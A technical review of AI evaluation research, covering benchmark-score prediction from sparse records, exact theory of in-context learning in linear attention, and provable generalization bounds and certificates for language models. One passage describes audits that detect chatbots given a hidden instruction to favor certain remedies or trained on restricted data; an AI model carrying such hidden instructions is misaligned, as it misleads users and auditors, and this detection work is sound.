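### When models have answered different questions

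The basic method compares models only on questions they have all answered, but real records have many gaps. In Every Eval Ever, a public store of results for 165 models and 36 benchmarks, only 15 percent of possible model-benchmark pairs have any results, and 59 percent of model pairs have no benchmark in common.

In November, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extended the map to such records in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, with funding from the same AIQ award. Their method compares answers to similar questions as well as identical ones, and gives more weight to pairs of questions that are more alike. Suppose one model has answered a question about fuel ratios, and another has answered a different ratio question and a translation question, which have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the fuel question. If the first model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to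 the second model's ratio answer and 0.2 to its translation, the overall similarity is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74. The researchers turn these similarities into distances and make the map as before.

They proved that the position error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, even if no two models answer the same question. But the bound on that error grows as the questions put to different models become less alike. If the average similarity between those questions halves, the bound quadruples, and a model must answer 16 times as many questions to make up for it.

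A second theorem shows that, with enough reference models, the new version does at least as well as the old one with high probability, provided the method falls back on the old version unless the new one is clearly better in a trial. If the models share no questions, the old version can do no better than predict the average score. The new version improves on that only if the answers carry information about the score.

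The researchers tested this on 18 HELM-Lite tasks and 93 models, giving each model its own random questions. With one question per task, 18 in all, the average error was 13.7 points for the new version, 17.1 for the old one and 29.2 for the sample score. With eight questions per task, the sample score was more accurate than both versions, with an average error of 9.2 points compared with 10.9 for the new version. A mixture of the new version and the sample score did best, at 7.3. On 16 tasks and 45 models from Every Eval Ever, the mixture had an average error of 5.0 points with eight questions per task.

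The map can also predict a model's score on a task it has never attempted, using the model's answers to other tasks. With ten HELM-Lite models, the average error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for a method that fills gaps in the table of scores without using the answers. With all 93 models, the two methods were nearly equal, at 10.4 and 10.5 points. The answers seem to help most when there are few models to compare.

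The researchers removed results at random in these experiments, but in real records the gaps depend on who made a model, when it came out and how well people expected it to do. If developers tend to publish only their good results, a predictor trained on them could overestimate the missing ones. Helm and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

### Other properties of a model

The same map can predict properties besides benchmark scores. In the 2024 paper, Helm and colleagues used it to estimate how toxic and biased the outputs of 58 related models were. Given enough questions, they could estimate a model's toxicity and bias better from its nearest neighbor on the map than from the models it was derived from or helped to produce.

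Another experiment in that paper was probably easier than it looks. The researchers made 550 variants of one Llama model by adding different sentences about the statistician Ronald Fisher to its prompts, and predicted how often each variant would call him great. But they had only 50 original sentences, and made the other 500 by adding the name of a fruit, such as "banana", to one of those. A variant's nearest neighbor could therefore be almost a copy of it.

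They also tried to detect which of 50 fine-tuned models had been trained on questions about politics and government, a stand-in for sensitive data. Ten questions on that subject worked about as well as 50 on unrelated subjects. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes this observation in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, which also acknowledges the AIQ award.

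The researchers describe the difference between two groups of models as a number of separate directions. A question may reveal a difference along some directions but not others. Let ρ be the probability that a random question reveals nothing along a given direction. The probability that m independent questions all miss that direction is ρᵐ, so with R directions the probability of missing at least one is at most R·ρᵐ. The theorem adds a second term for having too few labeled models, which are models whose group is already known. Together, the two terms give an upper limit on the probability that even the best classifier using the map does no better than guessing.

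If there is one direction and 70 percent of questions miss it, the first term is 2.8 percent with ten questions and 0.08 percent with 20. More questions don't reduce the second term. A simulation with ten directions had 1,024 possible combinations of traits but only 100 models, and the classifier's error rate stayed near 50 percent however many questions the researchers asked.

"Better than guessing" is a weak guarantee, because a classifier that is wrong 49 percent of the time satisfies it. Helm and colleagues proved a stronger one, that the error approaches the lowest possible error if the embedding never gives two different answers the same numbers. They argue that modern embeddings come close to meeting this condition.

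The researchers tested the theory on three audits. The first repeated the search for political training data with 100 fine-tuned models. In the second, half of 100 chatbots had a hidden instruction to favor natural, time-tested remedies and products. The third used 120 systems that looked up company documents before answering, and some of these systems had access to restricted files. In each audit, the researchers used the labeled models' answers, not the content of the questions, to estimate which questions were informative. The questions they picked led to fewer errors than random ones. In the document audit, ten of them brought the error close to zero.

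The sorting of the questions was still rough. Its agreement with the researchers' own division into relevant and irrelevant questions was only 0.15 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because few questions were truly irrelevant. The classifier beat chance even with the questions meant to be useless.

The audits also depended on conditions that may be hard to reproduce. The researchers made every model themselves from a common base, so they knew which ones had the hidden property, and they trained the classifier on 80 of them. An auditor who wants to know whether a company's model was trained on restricted data would first need dozens of comparable models, some trained on such data and some not. If the company keeps the model's parameters private, outsiders may be unable to make these comparison models.

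## Exact predictions in simplified models of in-context learning

Cengiz Pehlevan's group at Harvard uses a description of a model's training tasks to calculate how well it should do on new tasks, whereas DKPS needs scores from many other models to predict anything about a new one. The group's calculation is exact only for a model far simpler than any chatbot, whose single ability is in-context learning.

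In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 6 and 4 with 12, and then gives 5, a language model will probably answer 15 without being told to multiply by three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares the examples to temporary training data and recommends linear regression as a testbed for studying in-context learning.

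In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) used that testbed to work out what happens when the tasks in test prompts differ from those in training. They acknowledge Pehlevan's AIQ award in the paper.

### A regression problem in each prompt

Suppose each prompt describes one fleet of trucks. For each truck, it lists features such as load, distance and age, along with the fuel used. The last truck's fuel figure is missing, and the model has to predict it. Fuel use depends on the features differently in each fleet, so the model must infer the pattern from the examples in the prompt.

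In symbols, example i has a list of d features, xᵢ, and an answer

yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ + εᵢ,

where ⟨xᵢ, w⟩ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and εᵢ is random noise. The list of weights, w, is the task. The features are random and independent, each with variance 1/d.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main simulations |
|---|---|---|
| d | Features per example, and weights per task | 120 |
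| ℓ | Solved examples in a prompt | 240 |
| n | Prompts in training | 57,600 |
| k | Different tasks in training | Varied |
| ρ | Variance of the noise | 0.01 |
| C_train, C_test | How the weights vary across tasks in training and in testing | Varied |

C_train and C_test are covariance matrices that describe which combinations of weights, called directions, vary a lot from task to task and which hardly vary. If the effect of load on fuel use differs greatly between fleets but the effect of age differs only slightly, load is a strong direction and age is a weak one.

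The model is a single layer of linear attention, which uses the plain similarity of two tokens without the usual exponential and so keeps the algebra manageable. After Letey and colleagues drop the terms that don't help in high dimensions, the prediction for the last example x is essentially

ŷ = xᵀ Γ ŵ, where ŵ = (d/ℓ) · Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Here ŵ is a crude estimate of the task from the examples in the prompt, and Γ is a matrix that the model learns in training and applies to every prompt. The estimate is off even when the answers contain no noise. With one feature, a true weight of 3 and inputs of 1, −1, 0.5 and −1.5, ŵ is about 3.4, because the inputs are slightly larger in magnitude than average. Γ corrects for such errors by shrinking the estimate most in the directions where training tasks rarely vary.

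### The error formula

For finite d the error depends on which prompts and tasks the model happened to see. Letey and colleagues let d, ℓ, k and n all grow without limit while three ratios stay fixed: α = ℓ/d, κ = k/d and τ = n/d². (The number of prompts has to grow with d² because Γ has about d² entries to learn.) In this limit the chance variations average out, and the mean squared error on test tasks settles at

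error = e_scalar + ⟨C_test, K⟩.

The angle brackets mean the trace of the product of the two matrices, divided by d. The first term, e_scalar, depends on how large the test weights are overall but not on their directions. The second is the misalignment error, and it is large when test tasks vary most in directions that training neglected. The matrix K depends on training:

K = q·F(σ) + (q·λ̃ − σ²)·F′(σ).

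F(σ) is the inverse of R + σI, where R is the covariance of the k tasks the model actually saw and I is the identity matrix. F′ is the derivative of F with respect to σ. The effective noise is σ = (ρ + c_train)/α + λ̃, where c_train is the average variance of the training weights and the correction λ̃ is zero when τ is above 1. The term q is the model's error on new prompts about its old tasks, divided by τ.

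This result gives the error itself instead of a bound. But the error is averaged over test tasks, and the formula is exact only as d goes to infinity. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, though simulations at d = 120 agreed with the formula.

### Matched and mismatched tasks

With unlimited training tasks and prompts, q and λ̃ vanish and K becomes σ²(C_train + σI)⁻². The formula can then be worked out by hand. In a direction where the training weights have variance c, the model multiplies its estimate by g = c/(c + σ). If the test weights have variance t in that direction, the error is

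ρ + the average over all directions of [t(1 − g)² + ((ρ + c_test)/α)·g²],

where c_test is the average of t. The first part in the brackets is signal that the model shrank away, and the second is error in ŵ that it let through.

Suppose the answers have no noise, each prompt has twice as many examples as features (α = 2), and the training weights have variance 1.5 in half the directions and 0.5 in the rest. Then σ = 0.5, so the model keeps 75 percent of its estimate in the higher-variance directions and 50 percent in the lower-variance ones. Always answering zero would give an error of 1 in each of the following tests.

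| Test variance in strong directions | In weak directions | e_scalar | Misalignment error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (same as training) | 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.109 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.156 | 0.359 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.406 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.063 | 0.266 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.203 | 0.250 | 0.453 |

Swapping the strong and weak directions raises the error by 30 percent, from 0.313 to 0.406. A benchmark made of tasks like the training tasks would not reveal this increase. The model does best when the test uses only its strong directions, even better than on its own training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove that this holds generally when τ is above 1 and the overall size of the weights stays fixed.

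Longer prompts at test time reduce e_scalar but leave the misalignment error unchanged, because the model keeps shrinking its estimates by the amounts it learned in training. Even with infinitely many examples in the prompt, the swapped test would still have an error of 0.203.

### A test on a small transformer

Letey and colleagues then tested whether the misalignment error predicts anything about a more realistic network, a transformer with two blocks, each with ordinary softmax attention and a feed-forward layer. They trained it on the same kind of regression problem, using 1,600 prompts with 40 examples each and 20 features per example. The variance of the training weights fell steadily from the first direction to the 20th, where it was about a fifteenth as large.

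The researchers tested the transformer on many other task distributions. In some, the variance fell across directions faster or more slowly than in training, and in others it was equal in a few directions and zero in the rest. For each distribution, they averaged the error over 500 batches of new prompts and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare it with four measures of mismatch. A correlation of 1 means that the test distributions are in the same order whether ranked by the measure or by the transformer's error.

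| Measure of mismatch | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Misalignment error, ⟨C_test, K⟩ | 0.99 |
| Simpler version, ⟨C_test, F(σ)⟩ | 0.98 |
| Ratio of test to training variance, ⟨C_test, C_train⁻¹⟩ | 0.96 |
| Inverse of centered kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity | 0.39 |

A formula for linear attention thus ranked the errors of a nonlinear transformer almost perfectly, but most of that success required very little of the theory. The third measure leaves out the number of tasks and the length of the prompts and still reached 0.96, and it could have been derived just by guessing that a model does worse on tasks that were rare in its training.

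Rank correlation also ignores the size of the errors. If the real errors were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the theory predicted 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would still be 1. The experiment therefore supports using the measure to predict which of two kinds of task a model will handle better, but it doesn't show that the theory could meet a target like AIQ's 5 percent for a transformer.

### When more varied training helps

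In this theory, whether training a model on more tasks improves its performance on a new task depends on the new task.

Suppose the training weights vary only in half the directions, with variance 2 there and 0 elsewhere, and again α = 2 with no noise and unlimited prompts. A model trained on very few tasks relative to the number of features has an error close to 1 on any new task. As the number of training tasks grows, the error on new tasks in the trained directions falls to 0.20. On tasks in the other directions it rises to 1.16, which is worse than answering zero every time. The error rises because the model has learned to rely on the trained directions, where its estimates for these tasks are only random error. In the simulations too, error fell steadily with more training tasks when training and test were well aligned, but when they were poorly aligned it could fall and then rise, or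 rise from the start.

An earlier paper from the group, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), studied matched tasks that vary equally in all directions. It found a sharp change when the number of training tasks, k, equals the number of features, d. The model memorizes its training tasks when k is below d and can generalize when k is above it. For long, numerous prompts without noise, the formula in the newer paper gives an error of 1 − κ, where κ = k/d, up to that point and zero beyond it. With 80 features, 40 training tasks leave an error of 0.5, 60 leave 0.25, and 80 or more leave none.

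Letey and colleagues extended this to tasks that vary in only some directions. If the tasks vary in 40 of the 80 directions, the change comes at 40 tasks. The choice of test tasks doesn't affect this number, but error stays high afterwards on test tasks outside the trained directions.

They also found that when training tasks are scarce, a model can do better on the test if its training tasks concentrate more heavily on the strong directions than the test tasks do, because it learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. Too much concentration leaves it unprepared for the other directions, and the advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. With unlimited tasks and prompts, training on the test distribution is best, because training then minimizes exactly the test error.

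*Specialization-generalization transition in exemplar-based in-context learning*, a conference talk, distinguishes models that generalize only to new tasks within their training distribution from those that also generalize outside it. It also adds a second axis of task diversity to the usual one, the number of tasks.

### Deeper models and different inputs

Letey and colleagues changed the tasks but always drew the features from the same distribution. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, another paper that acknowledges the AIQ award, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) also changed the feature distribution and gave the model L layers. In their theory, each layer acts like one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

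If the features vary in the same way in every training prompt, the model memorizes how they vary. With long prompts, one layer is then enough for a perfect score. But the model makes errors when the features change. If their variance in some direction is s times what it was in training, the formula gives a model with L layers an error of (1 − s)²ᴸ, where 1 is again the error from answering zero. At s = 1.5, one layer has an error of 0.25 and four layers have an error of 0.004. At s = 3, one layer has an error of 4 and four layers have an error of 256. Extra layers therefore reduce the error from a small change but increase the error from a large one. All these models would score perfectly on a test that resembled their training, so such a test wouldn't show this difference.

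Training on prompts whose features vary in different directions each time prevents this memorization. The model then learns a general procedure, and depth helps even with very long prompts. For features whose variance falls off as a power law, Bordelon and colleagues derived the error as a sum of four terms:

error ≈ c₁·t^(−β/(2+β)) + c₂·N^(−νβ) + c₃·L^(−β) + c₄·P^(−νβ).

Here t is training time, N is the network's width and P is the number of examples in the prompt. The exponent ν describes how fast the variance falls from one direction to the next, and β describes how quickly the unlearned part of the task shrinks as the model learns more directions. For a fixed amount of computing, the best depth grows in proportion to N^ν. If ν = 1, the best depth doubles when the width doubles, and if ν = 2, it quadruples.

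DARPA asks for this sort of advice about architecture in AIQ's second phase, but parts of it depend on the model's simplifications. The first term comes from a version that merges the attention matrices into one. When Bordelon and colleagues trained the matrices separately, the term's exponent became −5β/(5β + 2). For β = 1, doubling the training time then cuts the term by 39 percent instead of 21 percent. The exponent for depth stayed the same, and depth still helped in experiments with softmax attention.

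### A toy model that matched real language models

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a language model's loss falls so slowly during training. It extends the analysis from a simplified model to real language models. Pehlevan is one of the four authors, and the paper acknowledges his AIQ award.

The toy model copies only the last layer of a language model, which gives every possible next token a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Usually only a few tokens are plausible, so the gaps between scores have to become large. If b is the typical size of these gaps, then while b is large but still well below its ideal value, the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) is roughly c/b for some constant c, and its slope has magnitude c/b². Gradient descent moves at a speed proportional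 to the slope, so b grows at a rate proportional to 1/b². This means b³ grows in proportion to time t, so b grows as t^(1/3). The excess loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much training.

Liu and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. After the early stage, the fitted exponents were very close to 1/3 for models of different sizes, and the curves nearly coincided. OLMo, another open family, gave similar results. The Chinchilla law that Arora and Goyal used has an exponent of 0.28 for the amount of training data. With that exponent, eight times as much data would cut the law's data term by 44 percent, compared with half for an exponent of 1/3.

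This is good evidence that a very small model can explain something about large ones. However, the fit used a separate constant for each Pythia model to represent the loss that further training can't remove. In Pythia, the gaps between scores also eventually stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The solvable version of the theory can't account for that stage, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the parameters changing direction instead of size. Nor does an exponent alone identify a mechanism, since Bordelon and colleagues' first formula also gives 1/3 when β = 1, for an unrelated reason.

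### How much toy models can tell us

These results are for linear attention on synthetic regression, a setting much simpler than a language model. Bordelon and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Part of the gap is in the architecture. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Advantage of SoftMax Attention* that softmax attention has a statistical advantage on problems where the answer depends on a single token. For example, if one token in a thousand has a similarity of 10 and the others have 1, linear attention gives that token about 1 percent of the total weight, while softmax gives it 89 percent. Looking up a date in a long contract is much more like this problem than like regression, where every example contributes a little.

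The other part of the gap, the data, seems harder to close. The formula requires C_train and C_test, which the researchers knew because they had made up the tasks. Nobody has such a matrix for the tasks implicit in trillions of words of training text, or for the requests a supply officer will type next year, and it isn't clear what the directions in it would be.

Letey and colleagues answer the first part with their transformer experiment, where the measure worked for an architecture the theory doesn't cover. But that transformer still solved synthetic regression problems with 20 features, so the experiment doesn't answer the second part. Liu and colleagues borrow a more general argument from physics, that some results depend on only a few broad properties of a system. Their Pythia and OLMo results support this argument with real text, but only for the training loss, not for success on a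 task.

Research on transformers also supports the direction of the Harvard results, though it does not confirm any particular number in them. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* reports that transformers may struggle to learn functions from a prompt if the functions lie outside what they saw in training, and tend to fall back on a familiar function that fits the examples well.

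For now, the toy models are most useful for identifying what to measure. The papers give evaluators reason to vary inputs and tasks separately, and not to assume that a broader training set makes a model safer on unfamiliar work. Predicting a real model's score would require a way to estimate task alignment from actual text. A first attempt could use an open model with public training data, rank several kinds of task by estimated alignment before testing the model, and check whether that ranking predicts the model's scores better than a count of how often each kind appears in the data.

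## Proved limits on the error of large models

The Harvard group's exact formulas apply only to toy models. For real language models with billions of parameters, researchers can prove upper limits on error. Some cap how much worse a model does on new text than on its training text, and others cap how far its score on an untried task can be from the predicted score. DARPA wants such guarantees, but no public record shows that AIQ paid for any of the results below.

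### Short descriptions and new data

A model that has memorized its training data can score perfectly on it and fail on everything else. Memorizing takes space, so a model with a short description can't have memorized much. Compression bounds make this idea precise. Suppose the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, the n training examples are independent, and someone can write the trained model down in K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

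true loss ≤ training loss + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n).

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that the true loss exceeds the training loss by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). At most 2ᴷ models have K-bit descriptions, so the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most 2ᴷ·exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

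A model with 250 million parameters of 4 bits each has K = 10⁹ bits. If it trains on n = 10¹⁰ examples, the extra term is about 0.19, so a training loss of 0.10 guarantees a true loss of at most 0.29. The choice of δ hardly matters, because even at 99 percent confidence ln(1/δ) is only 4.6. Halving the extra term requires four times as many examples or a quarter as many bits.

An ordinary test of the finished model, on examples that nobody used to train or choose it, does better than this. K drops out of the formula, and 1,000 examples give a margin of 0.05. Compression bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why training works than for replacing tests.

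*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) reviews a related family of bounds, based on how strongly the trained parameters depend on the training set. If training on a different sample of the same kind of text would have produced nearly the same model, the parameters contain little information about the training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is that information in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This has the same form as the compression bound, but I is very hard to measure for a model that costs millions of dollars to train once.

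### Counting tokens as data

Tokens are not independent examples, because "York" is far more likely after "New" than after most other words. Whole documents are closer to independent, but there are too few of them. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. With 10 million documents, the extra term for the billion-bit model would be 5.9, which makes the bound useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Researchers had obtained meaningful bounds at the document level only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded their performance.

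*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the expected value of the next difference is zero. Azuma's inequality, a counterpart of Hoeffding's for sequences with this property, then allows every token to count as a data point.

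The guarantee covers only different next tokens after the same contexts. If the training text contains "The convoy needs 400 gallons of", the guarantee covers the case where the next word was "water" instead of "diesel". It doesn't cover an order for a convoy that never appeared in the text. The National Science Foundation, BigHat Biosciences, Capital One and Amazon supported this work, which came out in July 2024, before AIQ's deadline for full proposals.

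Language models also have no maximum loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. To cap the loss, researchers mix the model's predictions with uniform random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10 percent weight on guessing, every token gets a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss can't exceed about 13.1 nats.

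### A bound of 1.8 nats

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. Their bound applies to a copy of the model with its parameters rounded to b bits each and some guessing mixed in:

loss of the copy ≤ training loss + C·ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + rounding cost.

V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies around its expected value under the model's predictions. C is the length of the model's description per training token, and is almost exactly b·ln 2 times the number of parameters divided by the number of tokens, where b is the number of bits per parameter. In the paper's example, the model has 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, so C is about 1/9. That ratio of tokens to parameters is roughly the best for a fixed computing budget.

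| Term | What it allows for | Size in nats |
|---|---|---|
| C·ln V | The model's complexity | 1.2 |
| √(2C) | The guessing mixed in | 0.47 |
| Rounding cost | Storing parameters with fewer bits | 0.1 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. With Azuma's inequality, the largest term would have been about 2.6 nats instead of 1.2. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is at most 3.8. This means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14 percent on the training text (as a geometric mean), and the guarantee is at least 2.2 percent. Pure guessing would give 0.002 percent, so the bound is informative, but it is very loose because the gap researchers observe in large language models is extremely small.

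Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models, with 4 bits per parameter and 99 percent confidence. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to round properly. Their fitted curve for Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion. The loss added by rounding also falls, so the bound gets tighter as models grow. But the terms that shrink are small, and the two largest terms depend only on C and V. At 4 bits per parameter, those two add about 2 nats at any model size.

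For C to fall as well, larger models would have to store less information per training token. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do. In their argument, a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model. Each token takes as many nats to send as the model's current loss, and both copies then train on it, so the receiver ends up with the text and the trained model. If the loss averages 2.5 nats during training and ends at 2.0, a receiver who had the trained model from the start could have got the text with 0.5 fewer nats per token, so the model contains at most about 0.5 nats of information per training token.

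For Pythia, this estimate of the total information grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. If parameters and tokens both quadruple, the information doubles and the information per token halves. At the sizes tested, counting bits gave a better bound than this estimate. Extrapolation suggests that the estimate should give the better bound above 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Andrew Wilson, a co-author of the paper, is on the Maryland and New York University team whose DARPA award may be part of AIQ. The University of Maryland doesn't connect that award with the paper, which appeared in April 2025, a month before the earliest AIQ contracts on record.

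### A low loss can hide a wrong answer

Even a much tighter bound on next-token loss would be a poor guide to whether a model completes a task. Suppose a supply order has 200 tokens, one of which gives the quantity. Model A assigns every correct token a probability of 99 percent. Model B does the same for 199 tokens but assigns the correct quantity only 1 percent. Their average losses are 0.010 and 0.033 nats. Model B will order the wrong amount nearly every time, yet its loss is only 0.023 nats higher, about 1/80 of the 1.8 nats that the bound allows. A model can also have a higher loss and still write a good order, for example if it assigns a high probability to "Please ship" where the text has "Send".

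Training loss also measures how well a model predicts what comes next in text written by people. When a model generates text, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts unlike those in its training. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the quality of generated text may be more relevant.

One remedy is to use a loss that counts wrong answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, concerns bounds for models trained this way. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the problems are independent, the basic compression formula applies directly. If the starting model had not seen the problems, a developer needs to describe only how training changed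 it. With 10,000 training problems, that description must fit into about 280 bits, or 35 bytes, to guarantee with 99 percent confidence that accuracy on new problems is at most ten percentage points lower than on the training problems. A million problems would allow about 3.6 kilobytes.

*Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026) uses testing to bound the probability that a model correctly answers a random prompt. Programs generate the prompts, including distracting passages and synonyms. The guarantee is easy to interpret but covers only prompts that these programs can generate. Neither of these two works has a known link to AIQ.

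### Certificates for untried tasks

A theory can cover tasks outside the sample only if it assumes some connection between tasks. *Certifiable Evaluation* assumes that r capabilities per model and r requirements per task determine every score, apart from noise. The table of expected scores, with a row for each model and a column for each task, then has rank r, which is low if r is much smaller than the number of models or tasks.

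Suppose a model's capabilities are 0.8 in reading and 0.6 in arithmetic, and a new task gives each a weight of 0.5. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If an evaluator has measured only reading, and arithmetic could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

An evaluator with fewer than r tasks therefore cannot, in general, certify anything about unseen tasks, because two models can get identical scores on the whole benchmark and still differ in a combination of capabilities that it never measured. The possible scores on a particular task may still fall within a narrow range. If the new task had requirements of 0.9 and 0.1, they would run only from 0.72 to 0.82.

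If the benchmark has enough tasks, the paper gives a prediction interval for each unseen task. The interval's width is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the benchmark's table of requirements, which measures how well the benchmark covers the combination of skills it tests least. If one task requires only reading and the other only arithmetic, this value is 1. If the second task instead gives reading a weight of 1 and arithmetic a weight of 0.1, the value is 0.07, and the interval is 14 times as wide.

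Statisticians call this an oracle result because it assumes the requirements are known. In practice, somebody has to estimate them, for example from other models' scores on the task, and a completely new task has no scores. A possible alternative is *ADeLe*, in which researchers from Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València describe tasks and models with the same set of named capabilities, such as reasoning and domain knowledge. An evaluator could then rate a new task before any model had attempted it.

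*Certifiable Evaluation* tests its theory on 157 public models and 86 tasks from six benchmark suites. The effective rank was 8, so seven tasks would be too few. The paper also gives a procedure for choosing tasks one at a time. With tasks chosen this way, intervals designed to contain 95 percent of the true scores came within 0.8 percentage points of that rate, and they were half as wide as with randomly chosen tasks. The coverage supports the theory but doesn't show that the intervals are useful, since an interval from 0 to 100 would contain every score. Halving the width doesn't show this either, because the width could have fallen from 4 points to 2 or from 60 to 30.

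Siddharth Karuturi and six coauthors presented the paper at the ICML workshop where Shafto gave his keynote, but that isn't evidence of AIQ funding.

### How many numbers describe a model?

The certificates depend on r being small and on the tested tasks revealing all r capabilities. In the simplest case, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a single capability number, like a chess rating. Four other papers from 2026, none with a known link to AIQ, measured how many such numbers are needed.

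Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores, hid some of them, and tested which rank best predicted the hidden scores. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted the components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance in three score tables. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, and *BenchScope* (2026) calculated effective dimensions. Wang's measure is 1 if all benchmarks are perfectly correlated and equals the number of benchmarks if they are all uncorrelated.

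| Work | Scores analyzed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certifiable Evaluation* | 157 models, 86 tasks | Effective rank | 8 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks | Rank with the best predictions | 2 |
| Smola | 5,452 models, 57 subjects in one knowledge test | Components for 90% of variance | 2 |
| Smola | 263 text-embedding models, 56 tasks | Components for 90% of variance | 6 |
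| Smola | 118 models, 114 benchmarks | Components for 90% of variance | 8 |
| *BenchScope* | Open LLM Leaderboard | Effective dimension | 1.7 |
| *BenchScope* | BigCodeBench | Statistically significant dimensions | About 8 |
| Wang | 295 models, 12 benchmarks | Effective dimension | 2.1 |
| Wang | The top 148 of those models | Effective dimension | 4.8 |
| Wang | 49 leading models, 31 varied benchmarks | Effective dimension | 7.1 |

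All of these values of r are far below the number of benchmarks, so low rank is a good approximation. The value depends on the models, the benchmarks and the measure. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had only 23.3 percent of the possible scores. A third factor could be real and still make their predictions worse, because they had too few scores to estimate it.

The increase among Wang's top models is partly expected, because strong models differ less in general ability, so specific strengths and random noise account for more of the remaining variation. But for the 31 varied benchmarks, restricting the analysis to the top half lowered the figure from 7.1 to 5.7.

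A certificate also has to account for variation that the main components don't explain. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the components explain 90 percent of the variance, the remainder has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which already exceeds AIQ's 5 percent target.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions had a median error of 4.6 points. They also predicted the scores of 27 models from older models' results and a few of each new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error in predicting unknown scores, because the researchers counted each known score as a prediction with zero error.

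None of these analyses can detect a capability that no benchmark measures. Wang randomly split 12 benchmarks into two groups of six, 500 times, and in 92 percent of the splits the two groups had different top models. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) derives confidence intervals from people's votes between pairs of answers. It requires low rank and also that no single model or task category dominate any of the underlying factors. A military task that needs a skill no other category requires would violate this second condition, and a commander would most want a guarantee for that sort of task.

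### Without assumptions about the model

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows what an evaluator can prove without assuming low rank. The paper appeared at ICML's main conference and has no known AIQ funding.

Estimating average performance takes a manageable number of questions if the environments where people will use the model overlap. Take again the model that fails on supply requests with the day written before the month, which make up 5 percent of the test but 40 percent of requests in Europe. An evaluator who knows both percentages can give each of these requests a weight of 8 and every other request a weight of 0.63. The estimated failure rate for Europe is then 8 × 5 = 40 percent, without any new questions. This estimate is less precise than one from a test on European requests, and the evaluator may need about 3.6 times as many questions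 to match that precision. If the environments don't overlap at all, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to the number of environments.

Counting a model's failures precisely can take more than a million queries. Suppose a task has 2³⁰ possible inputs, about a billion, and an evaluator wants to count the model's errors to within 100. Wu and colleagues consider a model that either makes no errors or fails only on one hidden run of 201 consecutive inputs. With 1.3 million queries, the evaluator has at most a 25 percent chance of hitting that run. No strategy with that many queries can therefore guarantee a correct count two-thirds of the time, even if the evaluator knows that the model is a fairly simple circuit.

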